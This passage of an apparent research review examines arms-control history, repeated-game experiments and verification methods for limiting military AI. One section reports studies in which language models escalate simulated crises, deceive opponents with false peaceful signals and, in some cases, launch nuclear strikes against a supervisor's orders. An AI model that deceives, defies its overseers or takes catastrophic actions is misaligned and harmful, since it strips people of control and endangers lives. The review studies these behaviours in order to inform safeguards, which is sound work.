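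Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships because these ships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Aircraft and armies were harder to limit, because airliner factories could switch to bombers and armies could expand quickly by calling up conscripts. France wanted inspections, which had worked in Germany after the First World War. Britain refused them because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. It worried, among other things, that France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany, would discover that the promise was hollow. In the model, inspections are dangerous because a rival could use the information in a war. The model leaves out Britain's additional fear of losing a friend's trust.

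The naval treaties held until the mid-1930s, when political change in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon them. Cheating was difficult because shipyards were visible, but this didn't prevent a state from leaving a treaty it no longer wanted.

There are two competing explanations for why SALT I succeeded in 1972 after talks on a freeze had failed eight years earlier. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit changes that made military missiles easier to tell from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that Soviet space launches and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the military missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. Both changes probably mattered, since silos helped distinguish the missiles only if satellites could see them. The second explanation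 is more discouraging for AI, because better satellites are little use where the permitted and forbidden systems look the same.

The two rounds of INF talks come closest to a controlled comparison, because they involved the same two countries and the same missiles. The missiles traveled on trucks and could be hidden from satellites, so both rounds depended on inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. After talks resumed in 1985, American officials proposed access to only one production plant. They also devised a sensor that could recognize a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Around the same time, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals wanted secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

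The inspection rules and the leaders' judgment of what secrecy was worth had changed more than the missiles and bases had. Coe and Vaynman measure the danger of inspections largely by what officials believed it was, so their theory can come close to the circular claim that governments accepted inspections once they considered them acceptable. But the case also shows that negotiators and engineers can make inspections less dangerous, which is encouraging for AI.

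### How much checking agreements contain

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, Uppsala University, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the strength of their oversight. At the strongest level, an independent body with rights of access verifies what states report. At the next level, states report on themselves, and at the one below, they can only raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

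The study came out of a two-day research event, and its categories are loose. It counts New START among the agreements with independent verification, although American and Russian officials inspected each other's forces under that treaty. The 40 percent figure also overstates the share of agreements that nobody checked. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty had no verification provisions, but each navy could see the others' shipyards.

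A companion study, Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features:

- the number of checking mechanisms
- how far inspectors can go
- whether inspections are automatic or a state can delay them
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover
- whether inspectors are independent
- whether the agreement provides for monitoring by satellite and similar means

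The first two count the most. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scores highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8 and the INF Treaty at 53.7. Treaties on more dangerous weapons score only about 14 points higher on average than treaties on less dangerous ones. The Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.8, about half the Open Skies Treaty's 36.5. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory.

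The researchers attribute the high scores mainly to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strong checks and had similar reasons to want them, while agreements among many states tend to be weaker. For AI, they expect reporting duties and checks triggered by certain events to be more feasible than deep access to systems or training data.

The Antarctic Treaty and the Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, score only 17.4 and 13.8, yet CNAS counts both as successes. Few states wanted to put weapons in those places, so there was little to police.

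New START had one of the strongest inspection systems in arms control, but the system didn't survive the collapse of relations between the United States and Russia. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the warhead limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to Wan and colleagues, this was the first time in decades that no formal system monitored the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties used in 2021, so both knew when it would end. Repeated-game theory predicts that a known end date weakens restraint, but the war in Ukraine is a more obvious reason for Russia's suspension.

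### What else makes restraint last

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) draws on history to identify when states want to limit a weapon and when they can keep to that limit. States want a limit when the weapon seems cruel, indiscriminate or destabilizing enough to outweigh its military value. They have given up gas but kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are more useful. States can keep to a limit if it is clear, their armed forces can obey it, rivals can check compliance, and few states have to agree.

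The table in the CNAS report, an earlier and longer version of the same work, lists 44 attempts at arms control since ancient times. It marks six as outright failures: the medieval popes' ban on crossbows, the 1899 ban on gas shells, the 1907 ban on bombing undefended cities, two attempts to limit submarines, and the 1980 rules on the use of land mines. Three of the six allowed a weapon in some circumstances but not others, and such rules have tended to break down in wartime. Simple bans have lasted better, though the table's successes include some bans on things few states wanted, such as weapons on the moon.

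Some rules failed because their drafters wrongly predicted how a technology would develop. The 1899 ban covered only gas fired in projectiles, so its wording did not forbid the chlorine that Germany released from canisters at Ypres in 1915. A ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held since 1995, perhaps partly because it refers to a weapon's purpose and not to technical details that can change. But it also leaves armies free to dazzle an enemy temporarily, so they give up little by complying. A rule based on purpose would be harder to apply to AI, since a single model can plan supply routes and propose targets.

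Accidents can also end restraint. Britain and Germany initially avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German aircraft that had lost their way hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. Germany had already bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, so the restraint protected only the cities of an enemy that could answer in kind. It broke down after a false signal like those in the Green and Porter model. Autonomous weapons may produce more such signals, because their errors are hard to tell from ordered attacks.

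James Morrow found the same dependence on retaliation when he studied compliance with the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, although democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that fear of retaliation matters much more than whether an agreement is legally binding. States have kept informal understandings and broken treaties. This supports the idea of self-enforcing agreements, but it gives little reassurance where the other side can't detect a breach or retaliate.

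### The argument that treaties bind only one side

*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) argues that American arms control has mostly harmed the United States. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organization skeptical of arms control. In this account, the United States strictly follows its treaties and even avoids programs that might violate their "spirit," while its adversaries ignore treaties that become inconvenient. The Soviet Union greatly increased its number of nuclear warheads after the 1972 agreements, and America's long pause in nuclear testing and its cuts after the Cold War did not persuade rivals to do the same.

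Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, extend the argument to AI. They expect that American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while members of the Chinese Communist Party would make sure the same rules were ignored in China. They also think China favors limits because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else. They add that AI is a general-purpose capability that inspectors can't count and cap like missiles. By their own account, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that makes this last point. Instead of a treaty, they propose that the United States and its allies deny rivals access to chips and the machines that make them.

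Part of this argument fits the models well. An open society has reporters, courts and employees who talk, so a breach there is more likely to come to light. If one country is more likely to be exposed than the other, the same penalty may deter the first and not the second. An agreement could correct this by giving inspectors more access to the more closed country. Washington wanted this kind of access to the Soviet Union, but Moscow resisted until the 1980s.

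The historical evidence is more mixed than Dodge suggests. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both superpowers added warheads. The United States had begun putting several warheads on one missile before it signed. The Soviet buildup after 1972 is therefore better evidence that states arm in ways a treaty allows than that they cheat. Under the naval treaties, the great powers similarly spent less on large warships but continued to arm in other ways.

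Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other powers knew about and did not punish. That was a failure of enforcement, and better inspections would not have fixed it.

The United States has also withdrawn from several arms control agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Withdrawal isn't the same as cheating, and Russia had violated some of these agreements. But a rival that expects the United States to leave after the next election has less reason to make concessions.

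Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, cite two agreements that they say survived Soviet cheating. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it developed a missile and encrypted test data in violation of SALT II. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did survive, but the United States stopped observing SALT II in 1986, citing Soviet violations as a reason. Their broader point that arms control can survive cheating still holds, because the two countries signed the INF Treaty a year later, before the Soviet Union had corrected the radar violation.

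A treaty can be worth keeping for the information it provides, even if one side breaks it. Egel and Vaynman report that Open Skies flights helped the United States respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014, although there had been concerns about Russian compliance since at least 2010. Governments can also share evidence from these flights without revealing their spies.

A deeper disagreement is over whether hostile states can reach agreements at all. Colin Gray, a strategist whose work Dodge builds on, held that arms control becomes possible only once relations have improved and it is no longer much needed. The timing of past agreements gives Gray some support. The INF talks failed in the tense early 1980s and succeeded after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and the 17 verified agreements of the 1990s followed the end of the Cold War. Egel and Vaynman reply that trust has never been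 a precondition, and that states need only believe the other side also gains from an agreement.

Vaynman offers an explanation that fits both observations. A state won't sign an agreement if it is sure its rival will cheat, and doesn't need a formal one if it is sure its rival will hold back. Agreements with intrusive inspections therefore tend to follow a political change that makes a hostile state doubt its earlier view of its rival. In September 1987, three months before the INF Treaty, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Their doubt gave them a reason to demand strong inspections and, according to Vaynman, probably also made the treaty worth attempting. If this is right, a change of leadership that leaves rivals unsure of each other may make agreements on military AI possible well before the rivals become friendly.

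### Agreements that states would have kept anyway

A high rate of compliance can be misleading, because states choose what they sign. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little more than the states would have done without them. Suppose two rivals consider 100 possible limits. They would observe 30 without a treaty and another 10 only with one, and they would break the other 60 even with a treaty. If they sign treaties only for the 40 they expect to keep, a historian will find perfect compliance, although only 10 of the treaties changed what the states did.

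The Uppsala studies can't correct for this, because they include only agreements that states reached. Vaynman and Volpe do better by starting from technologies, including ones no agreement covers. Even so, states may never have seriously wanted to limit some of these technologies. For example, Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles as strong support for the dead zone, but armies would have had good reasons to keep their trucks even if verification had been easy.

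Treaties face their hardest tests when circumstances change after states have signed. Governments that accepted limits on submarine warfare in peacetime did not expect to need unrestricted attacks on merchant ships, and they broke the rules when that need arose. Treaties between states that doubt each other are also informative, since a government that demands intrusive inspections does not take compliance for granted. Under the INF Treaty, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, many of them new, which they are very unlikely to have done without an agreement.

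Selection bias makes arms control look more successful than it is, but it also affects the sceptics' evidence, because cases with famous violations tend to attract study. A limit that both sides quietly observed, or an arms race that never began, leaves historians little to find.

### From missiles to software

The most successful verified treaties dealt with objects that factories produced slowly and armies stored in known places. A state could copy a targeting program onto thousands of drones in a day, so the number of copies is hardly worth counting. Biological weapons are a closer precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that are small, easy to hide and closely related to civilian research, and it provided no inspections. After signing it, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program into the largest in the world, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992.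 CNAS describes the convention as generally successful with some exceptions, but the Soviet program was a very large exception. Wan and colleagues warn that military AI could also end up with treaties and voluntary reports but no verification. Of the cases here, the convention best supports the claim that treaties bind only the parties that choose to comply.

States have sometimes avoided verification problems by limiting something visible in place of what worried them. Nuclear warheads were the main concern in the INF talks, but the treaty banned every ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, whatever it carried, because a nuclear missile was hard to tell from a conventional one. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could likewise ban all small armed drones, so that inspectors would not need to examine the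 software. Such bans also rule out uses that states would have been happy to allow. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the cost to their economies would have been immense. Small armed drones are now central to the war in Ukraine, so an army would give up a great deal by accepting a ban on them.

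Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting how states behave, instead of what they own, for technologies in the dead zone. Rivals can see some behavior without inspections, though they can respond only after the harm is done. But rules on how states may use a weapon have the worst record in war, as the submarine and bombing rules showed. That favors rules for peacetime encounters, like those in the proposed incidents agreement for autonomous systems.

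Inspectors could count the data centers that train the largest AI models, much as they counted missiles. But running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and copies can spread without leaving anything to count.

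## Experiments with human players and with AI models

In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs, change one rule and run the same game hundreds of times, whereas they can't learn from history what two rivals would have done under a different rule. Most players are students who earn a few dollars, so these experiments are better evidence of the direction in which a rule changes behavior than of how often governments would cooperate. Experiments with AI models are more directly relevant, because armies may hand some decisions to similar systems.

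### Whether people cooperate when they could

Experimenters imitate a rivalry with no known end by deciding at random after each round whether a pair will play again. If the chance of another round is 0.75, a payoff one round later is worth 0.75 times as much as the same payoff now, so this chance serves as the discount factor. When a game ends, each player meets a new partner and starts over.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pools the raw data from such experiments on the prisoner's dilemma. Its 2016 working version covers 15 studies with 2,415 players, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and chances that the game continues. The table shows how many players cooperated in the first round of a game. In the drone example, cooperating means showing restraint and defecting means deploying.

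| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation chance too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |

The grim-trigger threshold from the models of retaliation therefore helps predict when cooperation will fail. When players' patience falls below it, cooperation mostly disappears once they have some practice. But about half of players defect even when cooperation could last, so it is too optimistic to assume that states will reach the best available equilibrium.

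A stricter condition, risk dominance, predicts behavior somewhat better. Economists call cooperation risk dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks its partner is equally likely to play a grim trigger and to defect in every round. With the drone payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), this requires a discount factor of at least 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the grim trigger alone. In the pooled data, 63 percent of players cooperated in their fifteenth game when cooperation was risk dominant, and 20 percent did when it was not. Cooperation rates were high only where the payoffs met the condition by a wide margin.

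The payoff S also affects cooperation, although it does not appear in the grim-trigger condition. One treatment in the pool had payoffs equivalent to those of the drone game with S lowered from 0 to −15. Cooperation was very low, even though the continuation chance was 0.75, well above the threshold of 0.5. This supports Jervis's emphasis on reducing the loss to a side that holds back alone.

Kagel and Schley (2013), in *How economic rewards affect cooperation reconsidered*, tested whether people play differently when the same payoffs appear as 300 cents instead of 3 dollars. They used exactly the drone payoffs, with a continuation chance of 0.75 and 114 players. Players cooperated 58 percent of the time with payoffs in cents and 65 percent with payoffs in dollars, a difference small enough to be chance. By the calculation above, players in this game should cooperate if they think at least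 one partner in five will play a grim trigger, but more than a third of choices were to defect.

The same calculation shows how slow detection affects trust. In this example, the government has a discount factor of 0.855, as in the models of retaliation, and its rival either keeps the agreement until it sees a breach or deploys secretly from the start.

| Years before a breach comes to light | Lowest probability of an honest rival at which complying pays |
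|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | None |

With a four-year lag, there is still an equilibrium in which both states comply, but each would have to be more than three-quarters sure that the other will comply. If governments respond to doubt as the players did, agreements will fail well before the lag reaches the theoretical limit.

*A Continuous Dilemma* reports an experiment in which players cooperated much more when they could react quickly. When they could change their move at any moment during a 60-second game, the median pair cooperated about 90 percent of the time in most versions. Cooperation was less than half as common when the minute was split into eight periods, and it almost vanished in one-shot games. Rival patrol ships can react to each other as quickly as players in the continuous game, but a ministry that must first discover a rival's software update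 cannot.

### Practice and mistakes

A player's first game deserves more attention than experimenters usually give it. From pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that, for payoffs like those of the drone game with T lowered to 4, raising the chance of another round from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in the first game. By the fifteenth game, the increase is from 20 to 81 percent. Players learn the value of a long future by playing repeatedly with new partners. A player whose last partner opened by cooperating is 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game by cooperating.

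The United States and China will not get fifteen attempts at an AI agreement, each with a new partner. Their first agreement may look more like the first game, in which the shadow of the future had little effect. Governments may need less practice than students because they have historians and analysts and take longer to decide, but experiments on students cannot show how much less.

Distrust isn't the only reason people fail to cooperate. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) matched people with a computer and told them it would play a grim trigger strategy, which removed any doubt about the partner. Only 1 to 3 percent of the players followed the theory perfectly, and only 3 to 8 percent did so at least 95 percent of the time.

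People also seem to cooperate more when they play for real money. In a second experiment by Kagel and Schley, people played 80 rounds against a computer that copied their previous move, a strategy that rewards steady cooperation. Players who earned money cooperated 56 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 33 to 42 percent for those who played for pretend money. The paid players came from an economics department's pool of volunteers and the unpaid ones from a psychology department's, so pay may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result gives some reason to think that people take cooperation more seriously when the stakes are higher.

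Mistakes are the other complication. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. In the main version, a computer reversed one move in eight. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Similarly, an army that sees a rival's drone cross a boundary may not know whether the rival intended it.

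Players cooperated 49 to 61 percent of the time when the payoffs allowed a cooperative equilibrium, and 32 percent when they didn't. With the payoffs most favorable to cooperation, an error rate of one in sixteen did not visibly reduce cooperation (82 percent, against 78 percent with no errors), but at one in eight it fell to 59 percent.

People adapted to the errors by becoming slower to punish. After a partner's first defection, they went on cooperating 63 to 77 percent of the time in the favorable treatments, compared with 13 to 42 percent in similar games without errors. Many later wrote that they had given the partner the benefit of the doubt. The successful strategies did not punish a first defection, and many returned to cooperation after a punishment. This fits the earlier calculation that brief punishments work better than permanent racing when alarms can be false. Some players tried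 to exploit this patience by cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partner would blame the computer.

FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful repeat of the experiment. The result seems reliable for students who know the exact error rate. Rival armies would not know how often each other's software fails, and would have reason to distrust any figure the other side supplied. The players also averaged 1.3 seconds per decision and left with about $22.

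### Penalties and inspectors

In the inspection game, a heavier penalty reduces inspections and leaves the rate of violations unchanged. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested this with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Half could steal one another's earnings from a quiz. The other half could pay to inspect a particular person, and earned a reward if they caught a theft. A theft brought the thief 5 points. The penalty for being caught was 6 points in one half of the experiment and 25 in the other. Each person made 30 decisions.

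Theory predicts that the heavy penalty should cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent and leave thefts at 50 percent. Inspections fell by much less, and thefts fell too. Inspectors checked less often than predicted under the light penalty and more often under the heavy one, so the heavy penalty deterred theft.

This is moderately good news for treaties, because it suggests that stronger penalties won't simply lead inspectors to relax. But the deterrent effect depends on inspectors not working out the equilibrium, and an intelligence agency with a fixed budget and many targets may cut back on inspections more deliberately than students do.

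### A laboratory arms race

*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) comes closer to the subject, with a game played by 228 students at Monash University in Australia. In each of 12 rounds, both members of a pair earned a few dollars and could buy a "rocket" for one Australian dollar. A strike cost A$1.50. If the striker had more rockets, the other player lost everything earned so far and nine-tenths of all later earnings, and could never strike back. If the two had equal numbers, a strike ruined both. The instructions used neutral words, such as "token" for a rocket.

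A strike brought no profit, so players who cared only about money would never strike and would never need rockets. They behaved very differently.

| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|
| Each side sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | A$7.22 |
| Rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | A$7.60 |
| Visible, and one side starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | A$2.43 |
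| The same head start, plus trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | A$3.27 |

In the first version, one side pulled ahead in 17 pairs. Nine of these leaders struck at once, and four more struck later. Abbink and colleagues attribute the strikes mainly to fear that the other side would catch up and strike first. The models of restraint can account for fear by raising R or lowering S, but the prediction that nobody arms without a material reason clearly fails.

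The hidden version bears on the conflict between transparency and security. When players couldn't see each other's arsenals, 16 pairs became unequal, but none of the stronger players struck, because none knew it was safe. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, which implies that inspections can invite an attack by revealing a rival's weakness. However, secrecy saved no money on average, and a treaty limit would be hard to check without some visibility. A better design might confirm that a rival was below an agreed ceiling without showing by how much.

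Strikes were most likely when one side had a narrow lead. Of the 21 strikes in the third version, 15 came when the two sides were half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A side with a small lead had to worry about losing it in the next round.

Pairs that could trade were able to split A$7 in each round if they agreed on the shares within a minute. Otherwise, each side received only its ordinary earnings for the round, between A$1.70 and A$3.40. A strike ended the trade for both sides. Almost nine in ten bargains split the money equally, although one side had stronger weapons. The result supports linking arms control to something that both sides would lose in a conflict. However, trading pairs also had more money at stake, so the experiment can't separate the effect of bargaining from that of the larger sum.

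In a later experiment on preventive war by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), one player grew stronger over two stages. That player made an offer in each stage, and the declining player could accept it or fight. War was less common when the shift in power was small and when the rising player could make binding commitments about its future conduct. Communication and repeated play also reduced war. A country that expects its rival to gain a lead in AI faces the same problem as the declining player, and the rival would find it hard to make a binding promise to limit its use of that lead.

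### What legislators said they wanted

Experimenters choose their players' payoffs, but researchers have to find out what governments' payoffs are. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, surveyed members of the US Senate, used other respondents to stand in for the Soviet elite, and reviewed political declarations from both countries. The evidence suggested what Plous called a perceptual dilemma, in which the two sides don't share one payoff table and each misreads the other's payoffs.

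In a perceptual dilemma, each side prefers shared restraint to breaking out (C above T in the notation used here) but believes that its rival prefers to break out. Both then arm, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma, and an observer who saw only the weapons could not tell the two situations apart. Reassurance could work in a perceptual dilemma. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, thought that American and Soviet preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but that the perceptual dilemma fitted the arms race better by its end.

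Legislators may tell a researcher that they prefer mutual restraint because the answer sounds respectable. They lose nothing by saying so, as with the promises that Aumann thought uninformative. The surveys are therefore better evidence that legislators misjudge their rivals than that they would give up a lead of their own.

### Language models in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, play 1,224 two-player games of many types, each lasting ten rounds. The prompts described the payoffs in words, labeled the options with neutral letters and included the results of earlier rounds.

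In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 behaved like a player using a strict grim trigger strategy. When a program defected once and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It also defected throughout when the researchers told it in advance that the program would defect only once. But when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in the third round.

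The players knew the game would last ten rounds, and the equilibrium in such a game is to defect every time, so some of this harshness was correct play. The same harshness would be harmful in a rivalry with false alarms, because the first mistake would start a permanent arms race. Adding one sentence to the prompt made GPT-4 cooperate again after a defection.

GPT-4 did badly in games where two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. In Fearon's model, states face this problem when they hold out for different versions of a deal. People often solve such games by taking turns. GPT-4 failed to match a partner that took turns, but it coordinated better when the researchers first asked it to predict the partner's next move.

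Later models differ from one another as much as from people. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros that collected nearly 32,000 decisions in prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile environments, where cooperation ruined them. Anthropic's Claude adjusted to its opponent. AI models apparently don't all cooperate at the same rate, so if a state delegated decisions to one, its behavior would depend on which model it chose.

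### Language models in simulated crises

The early evidence on how AI models behave in crises comes from Rivera and colleagues (2024). According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, played leaders who could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, while another model described the consequences. All five showed a statistically significant initial escalation, sometimes with little warning. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation overall, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

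Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve newer models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen 2.5. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the models took catastrophic actions and deceived others in simulations without being told to, and in some cases launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Models built to reason at greater length were no safer. These results cast doubt on the hope that only early systems would escalate.

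Payne ran the most detailed of these simulations, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Each also sent a public signal of its intentions, which could be false.

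The models often sent peaceful signals while preparing to attack. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and when both sides' threats were highly credible, the conflict sped up. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Eighteen of the 21 games ended in a knockout.

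Deadlines sharply changed how the models played. Claude won all of its games against other models without a deadline and a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. Each rate is based on only four to eight games, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the reversal fits the theory that a known last round weakens restraint, which is a reason for caution about agreements with a fixed expiry date.

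Payne's game did not include an arms agreement, and it rewarded the side that came out ahead. Prompting a model to play the leader of a nuclear power in a crisis may also lead it to produce the kind of story that usually follows such an opening. Human players escalate too, as the students with their rockets did, so a high rate of escalation alone doesn't prove that a model is worse than a person.

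Payne reports one comparison with people, in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave national security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario's wording changed their behavior a lot. They also did not meaningfully distinguish between different kinds of opponent. Because the models are so sensitive to wording, it would be unwise to treat any of these rates as a forecast. A military would also use its own instructions, training and controls, so its system might be more or less dangerous than the commercial models that researchers can test.

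Prompted models nevertheless have one advantage over students as evidence. A student is only a proxy for a minister, whereas a commercial model may be closely related to the system that the minister's staff will use. Testing it can reveal a real defect, even if the test can't show how often that defect would matter.

### When a delegated system breaks the agreement

The models of arms control treat each state as a single player that decides whether to comply. Suppose two governments want to keep a limit on autonomous strikes, but each has authorized software to respond to threats along a disputed border. One system misidentifies a patrol as an attack and fires. Its government has broken the agreement without deciding to, and the other government must judge whether the breach was deliberate.

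In the repeated game with false alarms, such a breach works much like an alarm in a year when both leaders meant to comply. The table below uses the earlier version with a discount factor of 0.9 and inspectors who catch every real breach, and it leaves out the direct damage from the errant system.

| Chance of an alarm in a year when both leaders comply | Shortest period of racing that deters deliberate cheating | Average payoff a year |
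|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 2.7 |
| 20% | 2 years | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4 years | 2.0 |
| 40% | 8 years | 1.7 |
| 45% | None | 1 |

As accidents become more common, states need longer punishments to deter real cheating, and they carry out those punishments more often. Above an accident rate of about 44 percent, no punishment deters cheating and both states race. An agreement can therefore collapse even though neither government wanted to leave it.

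Forgiveness would help, as it did for the players whose moves the computer sometimes reversed. But some of those players abused it, and a government could do the same by ordering a breach and blaming the software. If the agreement holds a state responsible for everything its systems do, the excuse no longer works, and the state has a reason to test its software before fielding it. The drawback is that the state will sometimes be penalized for an honest failure, which makes joining less attractive.

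The choice of model also affects retaliation. A system that never forgives would turn one accident into a permanent arms race. One that never accepts a loss, as in Payne's crises, could not make amends for a violation by holding back for a year. If a system also sends the messages, it may promise restraint over a hotline while preparing a strike, and the other side would reasonably hold the system's government to that promise.

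Some of the models in Xu's tests acted against their supervisor's commands, so instructions alone are a weak safeguard. Leaders who want to be sure of keeping a promise would have to make the system unable to break it, for example by putting the release of a weapon behind a switch that only a person can operate. This slows the response to a real attack, so a government will be more willing to accept it if its rival accepts the same delay and can show that it has.

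## Technical evidence on whether limits on military AI can be verified

A government that puts a person-operated switch in its weapons still has to convince its rival that the switch is there and that software can't bypass it. Nuclear inspectors could settle some such questions with a measurement. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by using a radiation detector to measure their different patterns of neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with AI, which has no comparable test. The Soviet Union couldn't have changed the reading without removing the warheads that made the SS-20 dangerous, but an engineer can remove a drone's autonomous mode before an inspection and put it back afterwards.

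How much inspectors can learn about an AI model depends mostly on its size. They can count the thousands of specialized chips used to train a very large model, but engineers can train a small drone's targeting program on equipment that many universities own.

### The nuclear record

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed monitoring under nonproliferation treaties, American-Soviet arms limits and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest monitoring system in each of these three categories has had no known major failure, though few states have tested these systems by trying to cheat.

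Weaker verification systems did fail. The IAEA's older rules let inspectors check the sites a state had declared. Baker found no state that had diverted a significant quantity of material from such a site, but Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities elsewhere, and the inspectors missed them. The IAEA later investigated undeclared sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly because intelligence agencies had told it where to look. Careful inspection of declared sites seems to push a determined cheater toward undeclared ones, where detection depends on spies and satellites.

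Baker concludes that checks on AI chips would face problems no worse than those that nuclear negotiators managed, if governments prepare. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and states would have to set up a limited system that they could expand quickly. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones; the superpowers, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The conclusion applies only to AI trained on very large numbers of specialized chips.

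Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analyzed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. The IAEA relies more on cameras and seals. The three researchers recommend continuous monitoring for AI computing too, with visits to investigate anomalies. Their comparison doesn't measure which method catches more cheating. Institutions mostly oversee civilian industry, where states probably object less to cameras.

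### Finding chips and data centers

Inspectors have a better chance of verifying a cap on computing power than other limits on military AI. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' science advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of those chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory.

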